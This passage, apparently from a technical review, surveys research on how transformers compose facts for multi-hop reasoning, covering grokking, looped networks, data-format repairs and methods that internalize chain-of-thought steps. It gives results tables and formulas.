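To test whether the network could use these states, the researchers moved them from one question to another. If the state at "wife" represents Michelle in a usable form, inserting it into a question about someone's boss's employer should change the answer to Michelle's employer. The answer almost never changed this way in the first stage but often did later, mainly when the state was inserted in the middle layers at the first relation.

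In the first stage, different routes to the same bridge entity produced scattered state vectors, even though the lens could decode the entity from most of them. In the second stage, the vectors for each entity clustered together, so a second lookup learned from one route could work for the others. Clustering alone wasn't enough. In the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, the clusters formed early, but accuracy on new combinations rose only gradually.

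### Does grokking create a new reasoning path?

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (January 2026), He, Zhang and colleagues question whether the long wait gives a network a new way of reasoning. They used a transformer that shares weights between layers, so both hops can use the same stored facts. Training accuracy levelled off after about 100,000 updates. On questions built from set-aside facts, the bridge entity became readable over the next 200,000 updates, and accuracy stabilized only after a million.

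They compared this network with one trained on extra examples. Each extra example paired a set-aside fact with an ordinary one, so the set-aside facts appeared in both positions during training, but the test questions themselves never did. This second network learned to answer the test questions within 300,000 updates. Whenever it answered correctly, the logit lens showed the right bridge entity in the middle layers, as in the network that had grokked. They conclude that both networks use the same reasoning path. They think this path forms early for ordinary facts and that grokking gradually connects the set-aside facts to it.

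This sounds like a contradiction of the 2024 account, but the two experiments measured different things.

| | Wang and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Separate weights | Shared weights |
| Ratio of inferred to atomic facts | 7.2, and 9.0 for the circuit analysis | 18.0 |
| Delay measured on | New combinations of ordinary facts | Combinations of set-aside facts |
| Evidence for the path | Logit lens and causal tracing | Logit lens |

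Wang and colleagues also saw ordinary facts combine without a delay at a ratio of 18.0, so their account would predict an early path for those facts. Both teams agree that the bridge entity can be readable well before the network answers correctly, and that enough two-hop examples remove the long delay.

The real disagreement is over whether grokked and non-grokked networks reason identically, and the logit lens is weak evidence that they do. In Wang and colleagues' network, the lens detected the bridge entity even at the start of grokking, but causal tracing showed that the entity had little influence on the answer at that point. Two networks can therefore give the same lens readings but differ in the second hop. He and colleagues' results do count against the idea that a general skill arrives suddenly in grokking, although Wang and colleagues had already described the circuit as forming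 gradually.

In a more original test, He and colleagues checked whether the finished circuit works with new facts. They trained their networks further on 2,000 new atomic facts, along with 8,000 old ones and the two-hop examples that those old facts supported. The network that had grokked could immediately use a new fact as the first hop and an old one as the second. When the new fact came second, the network usually found the bridge entity but failed to complete the answer. The network trained with extra examples did equally well and had the same weakness. Shared weights evidently don't guarantee that a newly learned fact is available for both hops.

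A third network received extra examples with the set-aside facts only in second place. Its test accuracy also rose late, so it appeared to grok, but the lens didn't reveal the bridge entity. He et al. call this "fake grokking". The lens alone can't establish that the network had no intermediate result, because Chang et al. found that networks may represent one in a form that doesn't match any token. The transfer test is better evidence for the label, because this network memorized the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones in either position.

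## Why does composition fail on facts never combined in training, and what repairs it?

A standard transformer fails because it looks up the second fact in its upper layers, but facts that appeared only singly in training are available only in its lower layers. Wang and colleagues trained their eight-layer network for 2 million updates, almost three times as many as it needed for new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations. It still scored zero on questions that combined two facts that had appeared only singly.

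Researchers have since fixed this failure in small networks, some by running the same layers several times and others by changing how each fact appears in the training data. Each fix works only under certain conditions, and the ability to combine facts can fade when a network learns to predict every token, as language models do.

### Why the upper layers lack the fact

Suppose Michelle's birth year is a set-aside fact. The network completes "Michelle, born in" correctly but fails on "Barack, wife, born in". Wang and colleagues found that two-hop accuracy on set-aside facts stayed at zero at every dataset size and every ratio of two-hop examples they tried. They attribute the failure to the two-hop circuit, which needs a second copy of the fact in the upper layers. The network learns to store that copy only from two-hop examples, which never include set-aside facts.

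If this is right, composition should fail permanently only when the second fact is a set-aside one. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang team that introduced LEGO) trained the same kind of network for 3.5 million updates and tested all four combinations of ordinary and set-aside facts. They confirmed the asymmetry that Ye and colleagues had found. Accuracy eventually passed 80 percent when only the first fact was set aside, but it stayed near zero whenever the second was.

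Zhang and colleagues also explain why training on a fact by itself doesn't teach the upper layers to look it up. In "Michelle, born in", both tokens are available from the start, so the lower layers can produce 1964 at the position of "born in", and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. In "Barack, wife, born in", the upper layers receive Michelle and "born in" and have to look up 1964.

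Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers used a linear formula to predict the final state at the relation token from the state in layer 5. The predictions were almost perfect for single facts but clearly less accurate for two-hop questions, where the upper layers did more of the computation. In the second, they blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the entity in layers 6 to 8 had little effect on single facts, but blocking attention to the bridge entity's position in those layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero.

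They then trained the upper layers, 6 to 8, to produce the answers for the set-aside facts. To represent those facts, they paired layer-5 states for entities and relations taken from ordinary two-hop examples. The training included no two-hop questions containing a set-aside fact, but the network's accuracy on the questions it had failed rose substantially. This extra training took less than an hour, after 263 hours of standard training. The improvement is good evidence that the fault lay in the upper layers, although using this method as a practical repair requires knowing which layer begins the second hop.

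The form of the input also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues instead fed the upper four layers the ordinary token vectors of each fact, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent when only the second fact was set aside. But it fell to about 6 percent when only the first was set aside, and was only about 4 percent when both were. They suspect that learning the same facts in two forms interfered with the network's existing representations.

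### Using the same layers for both hops

A looped transformer doesn't need a second copy of the facts, because both hops can use the same one. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2024 by sharing weights between the lower four layers and the upper four. With 12.6 two-hop examples per atomic fact, the network slowly learned to combine facts never combined in training.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied this repair in more detail in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. They used a dataset of the same size as Wang and colleagues', with 7.2 two-hop examples for each ordinary fact, and trained a four-layer network that ran its layers one, two, four or eight times. When the network ran its layers once, it never learned to combine set-aside facts. It learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the training data when it ran them twice, and after about 2,000 when it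 ran them four times. The extra loops also reduced wall-clock training time, even though each update required more computation.

Even with looping, the network took a long time to learn to combine set-aside facts. It first fitted its training examples, then learned new combinations of ordinary facts, and began to combine set-aside facts only after its accuracy on the ordinary combinations was nearly perfect. A standard eight-layer network, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, never reached this last stage.

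The logit lens and activation patching suggest why. On questions with two set-aside facts, the standard network produced a readable bridge entity only from layer 7, too late for another lookup. In the looped network, states from the first pass affected the answer, and the second pass could use the same stored facts. The late appearance of the bridge entity is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that set-aside facts can work as first hops. Training length may explain the difference, since Ye and colleagues saw the bridge entities of set-aside facts become more readable in layer 5 as training continued.

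Zhang and colleagues also trained looped networks on artificial facts and on natural-language questions from Wikidata5M, a collection of real-world facts. They compared GPT-style networks with ones based on the design of Meta's Llama models.

| Looped network | Data | Both facts ordinary | Only first set aside | Only second set aside | Both set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style | Artificial | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
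| Llama-style | Artificial | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style | Wikidata5M | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style | Wikidata5M | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

In three of the four networks, a set-aside fact was still considerably harder to use in second place than in first. Sharing weights makes the fact available to the second pass, but that pass must also identify the bridge entity. An entity in the question enters the network as a token embedding (the vector assigned to that token), whereas the bridge entity arrives as an internal state. Looped training brought the two forms closer. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.68 at the end of the first pass, compared with 0.35 at the same depth in a standard network.

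### More loops for longer chains

A looped network can also run more passes at test time than it did in training. Kohli and colleagues used the extra passes to answer questions with more hops than any in training. These questions contained only ordinary facts, so they tested longer chains but not the use of set-aside facts.

Training began with two-hop questions and added a hop each time accuracy passed 95 percent. A network that ran its four layers eight times learned chains of up to 16 hops. At test time, it struggled with longer chains when it used eight passes, but it reached 24 hops when it used more. Extra passes at test time also took a network trained with six passes from 13 hops to 17, but they did not help networks trained with four or fewer.

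Too many passes made the answers worse, a problem that Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. As the number of passes increased, the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer first grew and then shrank. The gap was also smaller for longer chains, so these failed first. Varying the number of passes at random between two and eight during training slowed the decline. The results also depended on the initial weights, which the researchers set so that each pass at first left its input unchanged. With standard initial weights, five training runs of one network behaved very differently from one another.

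In an earlier version of the experiment, networks trained on up to 40 hops solved 80-hop questions, but they could use a shortcut. Two entities in that dataset could lead to the same third entity, after which their chains were identical. The starting point therefore mattered less over many hops, and the network could guess the answer from the end of the question. Activation patching on 60-hop questions showed that only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut by making every relation one-to-one, so that different starting points always lead to different answers. The 24-hop result comes from this stricter dataset.

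### When looping isn't enough

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results from a plain looped network, which correctly answered 71.1 percent of new questions about ordinary facts but only 8.3 percent of those about set-aside facts. When they added three-hop questions to the training data and ran the layers three times, accuracy on three-hop questions about set-aside facts stayed near zero.

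The network did find the bridge entity. After the first pass, the logit lens gave the correct entity a probability of almost 1 for both ordinary and set-aside facts. But the state that carried it had a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with the entity's token embedding for ordinary facts, and 0.27 for set-aside ones. Fu and colleagues suspected that the second pass couldn't make good use of an entity in this unfamiliar form.

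To test this, they changed the state between the two passes of the trained network. They replaced the state h at the first relation with

(1 − α)h + αe,

where e is the rescaled embedding of the token that the logit lens ranked first. An α of 0 leaves the state alone, and an α of 1 replaces it entirely. At 0.1, accuracy on set-aside facts rose from 8.3 to 25.9 percent. At about 0.5, it approached 100 percent, as did accuracy on ordinary facts. The network therefore already had the facts it needed, and no further training was necessary to get the right answers out of it.

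DiscoLoop builds this correction into the network. Between passes, it adds a weighted average of token embeddings to the state at every position:

Φ(h) = Σᵥ pᵥ(h) eᵥ.

Here eᵥ is the embedding of token v, and pᵥ(h) is the probability the output layer would assign to v. If Michelle's probability is close to 1, the average is nearly identical to Michelle's embedding. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on two-hop questions of both types. In the three-hop experiment, DiscoLoop reached about 65 percent on three-hop questions about set-aside facts and about 90 percent on two-hop ones.

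The plain looped networks in the two studies faced different tests:

| | Kohli and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside facts | 5% of the facts about one group of entities | All the facts about a separate group |
| Entities in set-aside questions | Also appear in two-hop training examples, through other facts | Never appear in two-hop training examples |
| Two-hop examples per ordinary fact | 7.2 | 2 |
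| Plain looped network, two set-aside facts | Succeeds | 8.3% |

Fu and colleagues attribute their lower accuracy to the separate group of entities. None of those entities served as a bridge in training, so training never required the network to represent them in a form that the second pass could use. The number of two-hop examples may matter too. Zhang and Chen, who used the same two-group design, raised it from two to four per fact. Their plain looped network's accuracy on new questions about ordinary facts then rose from about 20 percent to 100 percent, but its accuracy on new questions about set-aside facts never exceeded 7.2 percent. No one has tried seven or more examples per fact with separate groups, so the two explanations remain hard to tell apart.

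Zhang and Chen also failed to reproduce DiscoLoop's success. In 32 training runs, with several variations of the method, the network never learned to combine set-aside facts. Fu and colleagues don't give the size of the model or all the training settings for this task, so the two versions may differ in ways that matter. Zhang and Chen traced their version's failure to the way DiscoLoop adds the averaged embedding at every position, including the one that produces the answer. This meant the network could memorize a two-hop answer in the first pass and copy it in the second, without using the bridge entity. When the researchers inserted a wrong entity at the answer position between passes, the network almost always gave that entity as its answer.

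Removing the added embedding at that one position prevented the copying. Two runs then reached 97 and 100 percent on set-aside facts, close to the originally reported accuracy. With a constant learning rate, accuracy rose as high but ended at 43 and 13 percent. These results support Fu and colleagues' diagnosis that the form of the bridge entity matters, but also show that their remedy can create a new shortcut.

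### Showing each fact in second position

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, left the network unchanged and altered the training data. They added a second version of every atomic fact, with a meaningless placeholder in front:

| Training example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Michelle | born in | | 1964 |
| Fact with placeholder | (placeholder) | Michelle | born in | 1964 |
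| Two-hop question | Barack | wife | born in | 1964 |

The placeholder moves "born in" to the position it has in a two-hop question. It also puts Michelle in position 2, where the network has to compute the bridge entity from "Barack, wife". The extra examples contain no new facts and no combinations of set-aside facts.

With this addition, a standard eight-layer GPT-2 answered all the test questions about set-aside facts after the usual long delay, while accuracy stayed near zero without it. The main experiment used a small dataset of 200 entities and 20 relations, with 12.6 two-hop examples per ordinary fact.

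Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the new training data one at a time. When only the set-aside facts had placeholder versions, the network failed to combine them, so seeing a fact in the right position wasn't enough. When all the ordinary facts but only some of the set-aside facts had placeholder versions, the network succeeded on only part of the test. When they kept all the placeholder versions but removed the two-hop examples, the network failed even on ordinary facts.

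They propose that the ordinary facts act as a link, because they appear both in two-hop examples and in the new placeholder format. This might work by saving storage. The network already needs a copy of the ordinary facts in its upper layers for two-hop questions, and it can use the same copy to answer their placeholder versions. If it learns to process the placeholder format in the upper layers, it will store the set-aside facts there too. When only set-aside facts have placeholders, nothing connects the format with those layers.

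The experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether this is what happens. Zhang and colleagues' account gives a reason to doubt it, because Michelle appears as a token in the placeholder version and the lower layers could look up her birth year at once. The network's success suggests that it doesn't rely on the lower layers alone. Its success also shows that a fact can become usable as a second hop without appearing in a two-hop example, though Ye and colleagues' results had suggested otherwise.

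The repair was less effective on a dataset of the original size, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Accuracy on set-aside facts rose later and didn't reach 100 percent within the same number of updates. The repair failed completely when only some of the set-aside facts had a placeholder version. Venuto and Venuto expect that longer training would close the gap on the larger dataset but lacked the computing power to test this.

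### Training an entity to map to itself

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tried an even smaller change to the data. (This is not the Lin team behind the arithmetic experiments.) For each bridge entity, they added an "identity bridge", an example in which the input and the answer are the same, such as "Michelle" followed by "Michelle". Networks trained only on these examples and single facts learned to answer some two-hop questions.

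Identity examples are added because a network trained on single facts doesn't have to represent Michelle the same way as an answer and as an input. Without them, the state representing the answer to "Barack, wife" did not work in place of "Michelle" in "Michelle, born in".

However, Lin and colleagues argue that their repair mostly produces a shortcut. They analyse a simplified one-layer network in which each input token x has a fixed score W[x, y] for each possible answer y. The network adds the scores of its input tokens and chooses the answer with the highest total:

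score(y) = W[Barack, y] + W[wife, y] + W[born in, y].

This network can't look up Michelle and then her birth year, because it only adds the tokens' scores for each answer. Training gives "Michelle" high scores for two answers, Michelle (from the identity example) and 1964 (from her birth year). It also gives "Barack" a high score for Michelle. Gradient descent, the standard training method, favours solutions in which related tokens share the same pattern of scores. "Barack" therefore takes on part of Michelle's pattern, including the high score for 1964, which links Barack directly to that year. The token "born in" raises the scores of all the years, and 1964 gets the highest total.

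Lin and colleagues prove that including identity examples in training works in the simplest case, with one relation for each hop and many entities. Under their assumptions, the correct answer always receives the highest score when training includes these examples and never does without them.

The method becomes less reliable as the number of first relations grows. Lin and colleagues varied this number from one to nine, always with a single second relation. Accuracy was nearly perfect with one first relation and then fell in the simplified network, a standard GPT-2, and networks modelled on Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma. A likely reason, based on the formula, is that the token "wife" adds the same scores whoever the question is about. If Barack has a wife and a mother, his token raises the scores of both their birth years, and the network can't use "wife" to choose between them.

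The parallel decline is evidence, but not proof, that GPT-2 uses a similar shortcut. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also brought the network's state for "Barack, wife" closer to its state for "Michelle", as we would expect if the network had begun to use the bridge entity.

Venuto and Venuto tried the identity examples in a harder setting, where any of 20 relations could appear at either hop. They again left out all two-hop training examples. The network learned its training data almost perfectly but scored zero on two-hop questions, even those about ordinary facts. They describe their experiment as an adaptation of the method, not an exact replication. The failure fits the decline that Lin and colleagues saw with nine relations, and a direct link from subject to answer is even less likely to work when the second relation can vary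 too.

### Training on every token

Like Wang and colleagues, Kohli and colleagues trained their networks to predict only the final entity in each example. Zhang and Chen asked whether a network that learns to predict every token would also develop and keep the ability to combine set-aside facts.

The plain looped network, a standard eight-layer network and DiscoLoop each answered at most 1.2 percent of the questions about set-aside facts correctly, however they were trained. Zhang and Chen therefore built a family of looped networks called Baton. In the most stable version, a separate set of internal states computes the bridge entity during the first pass and has no token to predict. The network writes the bridge entity's embedding into a slot that the second pass can read. The answer position cannot read its own guess from the first pass, which prevents the copying they had found in DiscoLoop.

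When it trained only on answers, this network reached 99 percent accuracy on held-out facts and stayed there. When it trained on every token, its accuracy rose to an average peak of 78 percent and then fell to 49 percent by the end, with six runs ending between 14 and 86 percent.

To find out which part of the training caused the decline, Zhang and Chen divided its effect on the network into three terms. After "Barack's wife's", for example, the next token could be any of ten relations that Michelle has, but the training data contain only about two of them after this phrase. Let q be the network's predicted probabilities, e the token that actually appears, p the frequencies in the training data, and p* an idealised prediction that gives all ten relations the same probability. The gradient, which determines how training changes the network, is then

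q − e = (q − p*) + (p* − p) + (p − e).

The first term moves the network towards the idealised prediction. The middle term pushes it to memorize which relations happen to follow each phrase, and the last term is noise from seeing one example at a time. Zhang and Chen generated the data themselves, so they knew p and p* exactly and could remove the terms by changing what the network had to predict.

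| Training targets | Average peak | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99% | 99% |
| Every token | 78% | 49% |
| Every token, without the noise | 93% | 73% |
| Every token, without noise or memorization | 93% | 58% |
| The same, without predicting the second relation | 100% | 99% |

Removing the noise helped, but accuracy still declined. Also removing the pressure to memorize brought no further improvement, so the decline doesn't depend on chance features of a particular training set. With the idealised targets, the decline came from having to predict the second relation, since accuracy held steady once Zhang and Chen dropped that prediction. With ordinary targets, dropping it raised the final average only to 61 percent, so other predictions must also reduce accuracy.

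The network still correctly answered every single-fact question about the set-aside entities, and in 17 of 18 runs it found the right bridge entity for at least 86 percent of the two-hop questions. Inserting the correct bridge entity by hand raised accuracy by no more than 18 percentage points. The problem therefore lay mainly in the second hop, which still worked for ordinary facts but increasingly failed for set-aside ones.

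Why this happens is unknown. Turning off weight decay late in training helped in some runs and hurt in another, and keeping the learning rate from falling didn't prevent the decline. Predicting every token may not be the only cause. When Zhang and Chen switched to rotary position embeddings, even the networks trained only on answers fell from an average peak of 99 percent to 82 percent. All these networks have only about 3.4 million weights, and every sentence follows one of two fixed patterns, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real language model.

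## Can a model learn with written steps and then do without them?

On some tasks, a model can learn with written steps and then do without them. In 2024, a twelve-layer GPT-2 learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps at 99 percent accuracy, after training that started with the steps and gradually removed them. The same network scored 0 percent when trained only on questions and answers. The approach works less well on word problems, and networks trained this way often fail on inputs unlike their training data.

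### Copying a teacher's internal states

The earliest version used three models. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, trained a teacher that wrote out its steps, a student that learned to answer from the teacher's internal states, and an emulator that learned to predict those states. (Knowledge distillation means training one network to imitate another.)

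A teacher with L layers that writes T intermediate tokens produces L × T internal states. The researchers kept one state per layer, taking each higher layer's state from a later token. They first trained the student to give the answer with these states in place of its own just after the question. They then trained the emulator to predict the states from the question alone. Finally, they joined the two models and trained them together on questions and answers.

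With this method, GPT-2 Small reached 97 percent accuracy on multiplying two four-digit numbers, compared with 29 percent after direct training. It reached only 10 percent on five-digit numbers. GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers instead of 12, reached 96 percent on five-digit problems, so the researchers suspected that the smaller network had too few layers for the calculation.

The student did not keep to the teacher's steps. When the researchers translated the emulator's predictions on word problems into words, the text resembled the teacher's written steps before the joint training but no longer made sense afterward. Yet GPT-2 Medium's accuracy rose from 9 to 22 percent during that training.

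### Removing the steps a few tokens at a time

In 2024, Deng and colleagues did away with the teacher and the emulator. (Only Deng and Shieber worked on both papers.) Their method, stepwise internalization, needs a single model, which first learns to write the step tokens z₁ to zₘ and then the answer y to a question x. Training minimises the loss

−log P(z₁, …, zₘ, y | x).

After the removal of the first s step tokens, the loss becomes

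−log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x).

The model no longer receives or generates the removed tokens, but it still has to generate everything that came after them. Once s reaches m, only −log P(y | x) remains, the objective of direct training.

Deng and colleagues illustrate the method with 12 × 34. Long multiplication splits this into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. They write every number with its digits reversed, so 48 becomes 8 4. This puts the ones digit first, which suits the way carries move from lower to higher places.

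| Stage | Question | Steps the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | | 8 0 4 |

By stage 2, the model has to add 48 to 360 even though 48 is not in the text. By stage 5, it writes only the hundreds digit of 360, and at stage 6 it writes the answer directly after the question.

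A linear schedule sets the number of tokens to remove:

s(t) = ⌊Δt / T⌋.

Here t is the number of updates so far, T is the number of updates in one pass through the data, and the brackets mean rounding down. Δ is therefore the number of tokens removed per pass, which was 8 for multiplication. The steps for multiplying two nine-digit numbers are 246 tokens long, so removing them all takes about 31 passes.

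Each removal changes the task abruptly, which made early training runs unstable. The optimizer, which turns gradients into changes to the weights, caused part of this instability. AdamW, the usual optimizer, scales each change using running averages of past gradients and their squares, and after a removal these averages still reflect the old task. Deng and colleagues therefore cleared them each time the schedule removed another token.

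They also let the model practise for the next stage in advance, a technique they call removal smoothing. It adds a random whole number o to the scheduled number of removals:

s*(t) = s(t) + o, with P(o) ∝ e^(−λo) for o = 0, 1, 2, …

With their setting of λ = 4, o is zero about 98.2 percent of the time, one about 1.8 percent of the time, and very rarely larger. The model therefore trains on a few shorter chains before they become standard.

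### Results on multiplication and word problems

Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on 808,000 multiplication problems of each size and tested it on 1,000 more.

| Training | 4 by 4 digits | 5 by 5 | 7 by 7 | 9 by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Distillation (2023) | 97% | 10% | not tested | not tested |
| Stepwise internalization | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

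The directly trained network has the same twelve layers as the internalized one, so it fails because of how it was trained, not because it lacks capacity. The result also casts doubt on the earlier suspicion that twelve layers were too few for five-digit multiplication. The difficulty more likely arose because distillation forces the reasoning into the states at one position, just after the question, while stepwise internalization lets the network spread it across all the positions of the question.

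On nine-digit problems, the internalized model was about 11 times faster than the model that wrote out its steps. It didn't generate the 246 tokens of working, but it still needed one forward pass for each digit of the answer.

These were striking results in 2024. GPT-4, with five worked examples in its prompt, solved 4 percent of the four-digit problems without steps and 77 percent with them, and it solved none of the nine-digit ones either way. (Other teams had trained multiplication directly with larger models or specially mixed data.)

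Deng and colleagues also tested the method on GSM8K, the collection of grade-school word problems, after expanding the training set to about 378,000 problems, most of them generated by GPT-4. The written steps contained only equations.

| Model | Direct training | Stepwise internalization | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
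| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

At the time, 51 percent was the best published accuracy on word problems for a model that wrote no steps, ahead of GPT-4's 44 percent. But internalization gave Mistral 7B only 13 of the 30 percentage points that written steps added, and gave Microsoft's Phi-3 only 3 of 46. One likely reason internalization worked better on multiplication is that all multiplications of a given size follow the same procedure, whereas each word problem needs its own sequence of calculations.

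### What makes the training fail

Deng and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and retrained GPT-2 Small on seven-digit multiplication to find out which parts mattered. The altered versions did worse than the full method, though even with the full method, accuracy fell to zero at one point before it recovered.

| Change to the method | Result |
|---|---|
| No removal smoothing | Accuracy fell to zero after about 50 removals and did not recover |
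| No optimizer reset | Accuracy fell to zero after about 100 removals and did not recover |
| Removing tokens from the end of the steps | Much lower accuracy |
| Removing 16 tokens per pass instead of 8 | Training did not converge |

Deng and colleagues suspect that the order of removal matters because the last steps depend on the earlier ones. If training removes the last steps first, the model has to compute them in the few positions between the remaining steps and the answer, whereas it can compute the earliest steps anywhere in the question.

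Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, also found that removing steps from the start worked better on modular sums. About a third of their training runs succeeded this way, and none did when steps were removed from the end. They offer a different explanation, based on position embeddings. As the steps disappear, the network has to replace many small calculations with one increasingly large one. This calculation always takes place right after the input if steps are removed from the start, but it moves to a new position at every stage if they are removed from the end, so the network has to relearn where to do it. The two explanations are compatible, and no experiment has distinguished between them.

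Success also depended partly on chance. Deng and colleagues trained two networks on nine-digit multiplication with identical settings except for the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the data. One solved the task after all the written steps had been removed, and the other failed. The accuracies in the multiplication table therefore show how well the method can work, but are little evidence of how often it succeeds.

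On eleven-digit numbers, accuracy was zero once all the steps were removed. Some of the partly internalized models were still useful, since they were more than 70 percent accurate and ran four times as fast as with full written steps. Rearranging the steps into a binary tree, which adds the partial products in pairs, did not help. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's limited capacity. They may be right, but the run that failed at nine digits shows that training can fail even when the network has enough capacity.

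### What has followed

Researchers have since used stepwise internalization to measure how many written steps a task needs. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) first trains models on full step-by-step algorithms. It then removes 16 tokens per stage until 128 are left, and 8 per stage after that, while tracking how accuracy changes.

Other methods replace the written steps with continuous vectors that the model feeds back into itself before it answers, so they keep some of the serial computation that stepwise internalization gives up. Coconut, for example, makes this replacement in stages, starting from the beginning of the chain (*Do Latent Tokens Think?*, 2025). *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on GSM8K with GPT-2. Stepwise internalization reached 30 percent, Coconut 37 percent and a similar method called CODI 42 percent,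 while the model with written steps reached 43 percent. On three other collections of word problems, which the models had not trained on, direct training averaged 21 percent, stepwise internalization 30 percent and written steps 45 percent.

*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) also uses a teacher, but with modern reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The teacher and the student are copies of the same model. The teacher is given the problem and some or all of the reasoning it generated earlier, while the student is given only the problem. The student generates a response, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards the teacher's. The student thus learns to respond as if it had already been given the hidden reasoning.

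The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B when Kalwar and colleagues hid all the reasoning from the student. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | Colouring accuracy | Colouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with reasoning | 94% | 2,300 | 92% | 6,000 |
| Original, without reasoning | 86% | 260 | 29% | 1,500 |
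| After training | 92% | about 290 | 12% | 70 |

The GSM8K responses were still about 290 tokens long, which leaves plenty of room for written arithmetic, even though the result looks like a near-complete success. On colouring, the trained model wrote only about 70 tokens and did worse than before training. When Kalwar and colleagues hid 30 to 70 percent of the reasoning instead, the student scored 4 to 5 points higher than the teacher on colouring and wrote half to two-thirds as many tokens. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. The method shortens reasoning well, but the colouring result suggests that some problems still require much of the reasoning to be written out.

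### Why the final answer alone teaches so little

Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain how removing steps can succeed where direct training fails. Both study parity with a hidden subset. The input is a string of n random bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of bits in a fixed subset of size k are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn from examples which k bits matter.

Suppose the hidden bits are numbers 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the network has found three of them. The fourth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the network still gets the answer right only half the time, the same as if it had found none. Training follows small improvements, and here there are none until the whole subset is right. If 16 of 30 bits count, there are about 145 million possible subsets.

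When the bits are random, the parities of any two different subsets are uncorrelated, so the average gradient contains almost no information about which subset is the hidden one. Kim and Suzuki formalized this in 2024. They proved that gradient-based training on final answers can do hardly better than guessing when k grows in proportion to n, the gradients may contain small errors, and the numbers of examples and updates grow only polynomially in n. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result.

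Written steps remove the difficulty, because each step depends on only two earlier tokens. If the first step is the parity of bits 2 and 3, the network only has to find that pair among the 435 possible pairs of 30 bits. The remaining problem is to keep what the network has learned when the steps are removed.

### One level of a tree per layer

Huang and colleagues arrange the steps as a tree. With hidden bits 1, 1, 0 and 1, the steps look like this:

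| Level | Values | How to get them |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden bits | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Part of the input |
| Pairs | 0, 1 | Parity of the first two bits and of the last two |
| Answer | 1 | Parity of the two pair results |

The training removes the written steps one level at a time. In the first stage, the text contains all the steps, and the first layer learns to compute the pair results from the input. In the second stage, zeros replace the pair results, so the second layer has to build on the values that the first layer computes internally. Each further stage replaces another level with zeros and trains another layer.

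With 16 hidden bits there are 15 results, including the answer. The four stages blank out 0, 8, 12 and 14 of them. For k hidden bits, the method needs log₂ k stages and the same number of layers, whereas removing one result at a time would take k − 1 stages.

Their theorem requires a single update and on the order of n^(2+ε) new examples per stage, where ε can be any small positive number. For large enough n, the error in the network's output is then at most e^(−Ω(n^(ε/16))), with probability at least 1 − e^(−Ω(n^(ε/2))). (Ω stands for growth at least as fast as the expression in brackets, up to a constant factor.) The network needs that many examples because the gradient pointing to the two correct tokens is about 1/n² in size, and random variation must stay below it.

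The proof assumes a network with much of the solution built in, so the network has to learn only which two tokens to combine for each result. Training adjusts only the attention weights, which depend on the positions of tokens and not on their values. A fixed function computes the parity of two values from their average, fixed gates assign each level of the tree to a layer, and a mask stops tokens from attending to their own level or higher ones. After each update, the researchers round the weights to whole numbers, which keeps finished layers from changing.

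Deng and colleagues' method also differs in that the text gets shorter as steps disappear. Here the zeros stay in place, and at test time the network can use their positions to hold intermediate results. It still answers in one forward pass.

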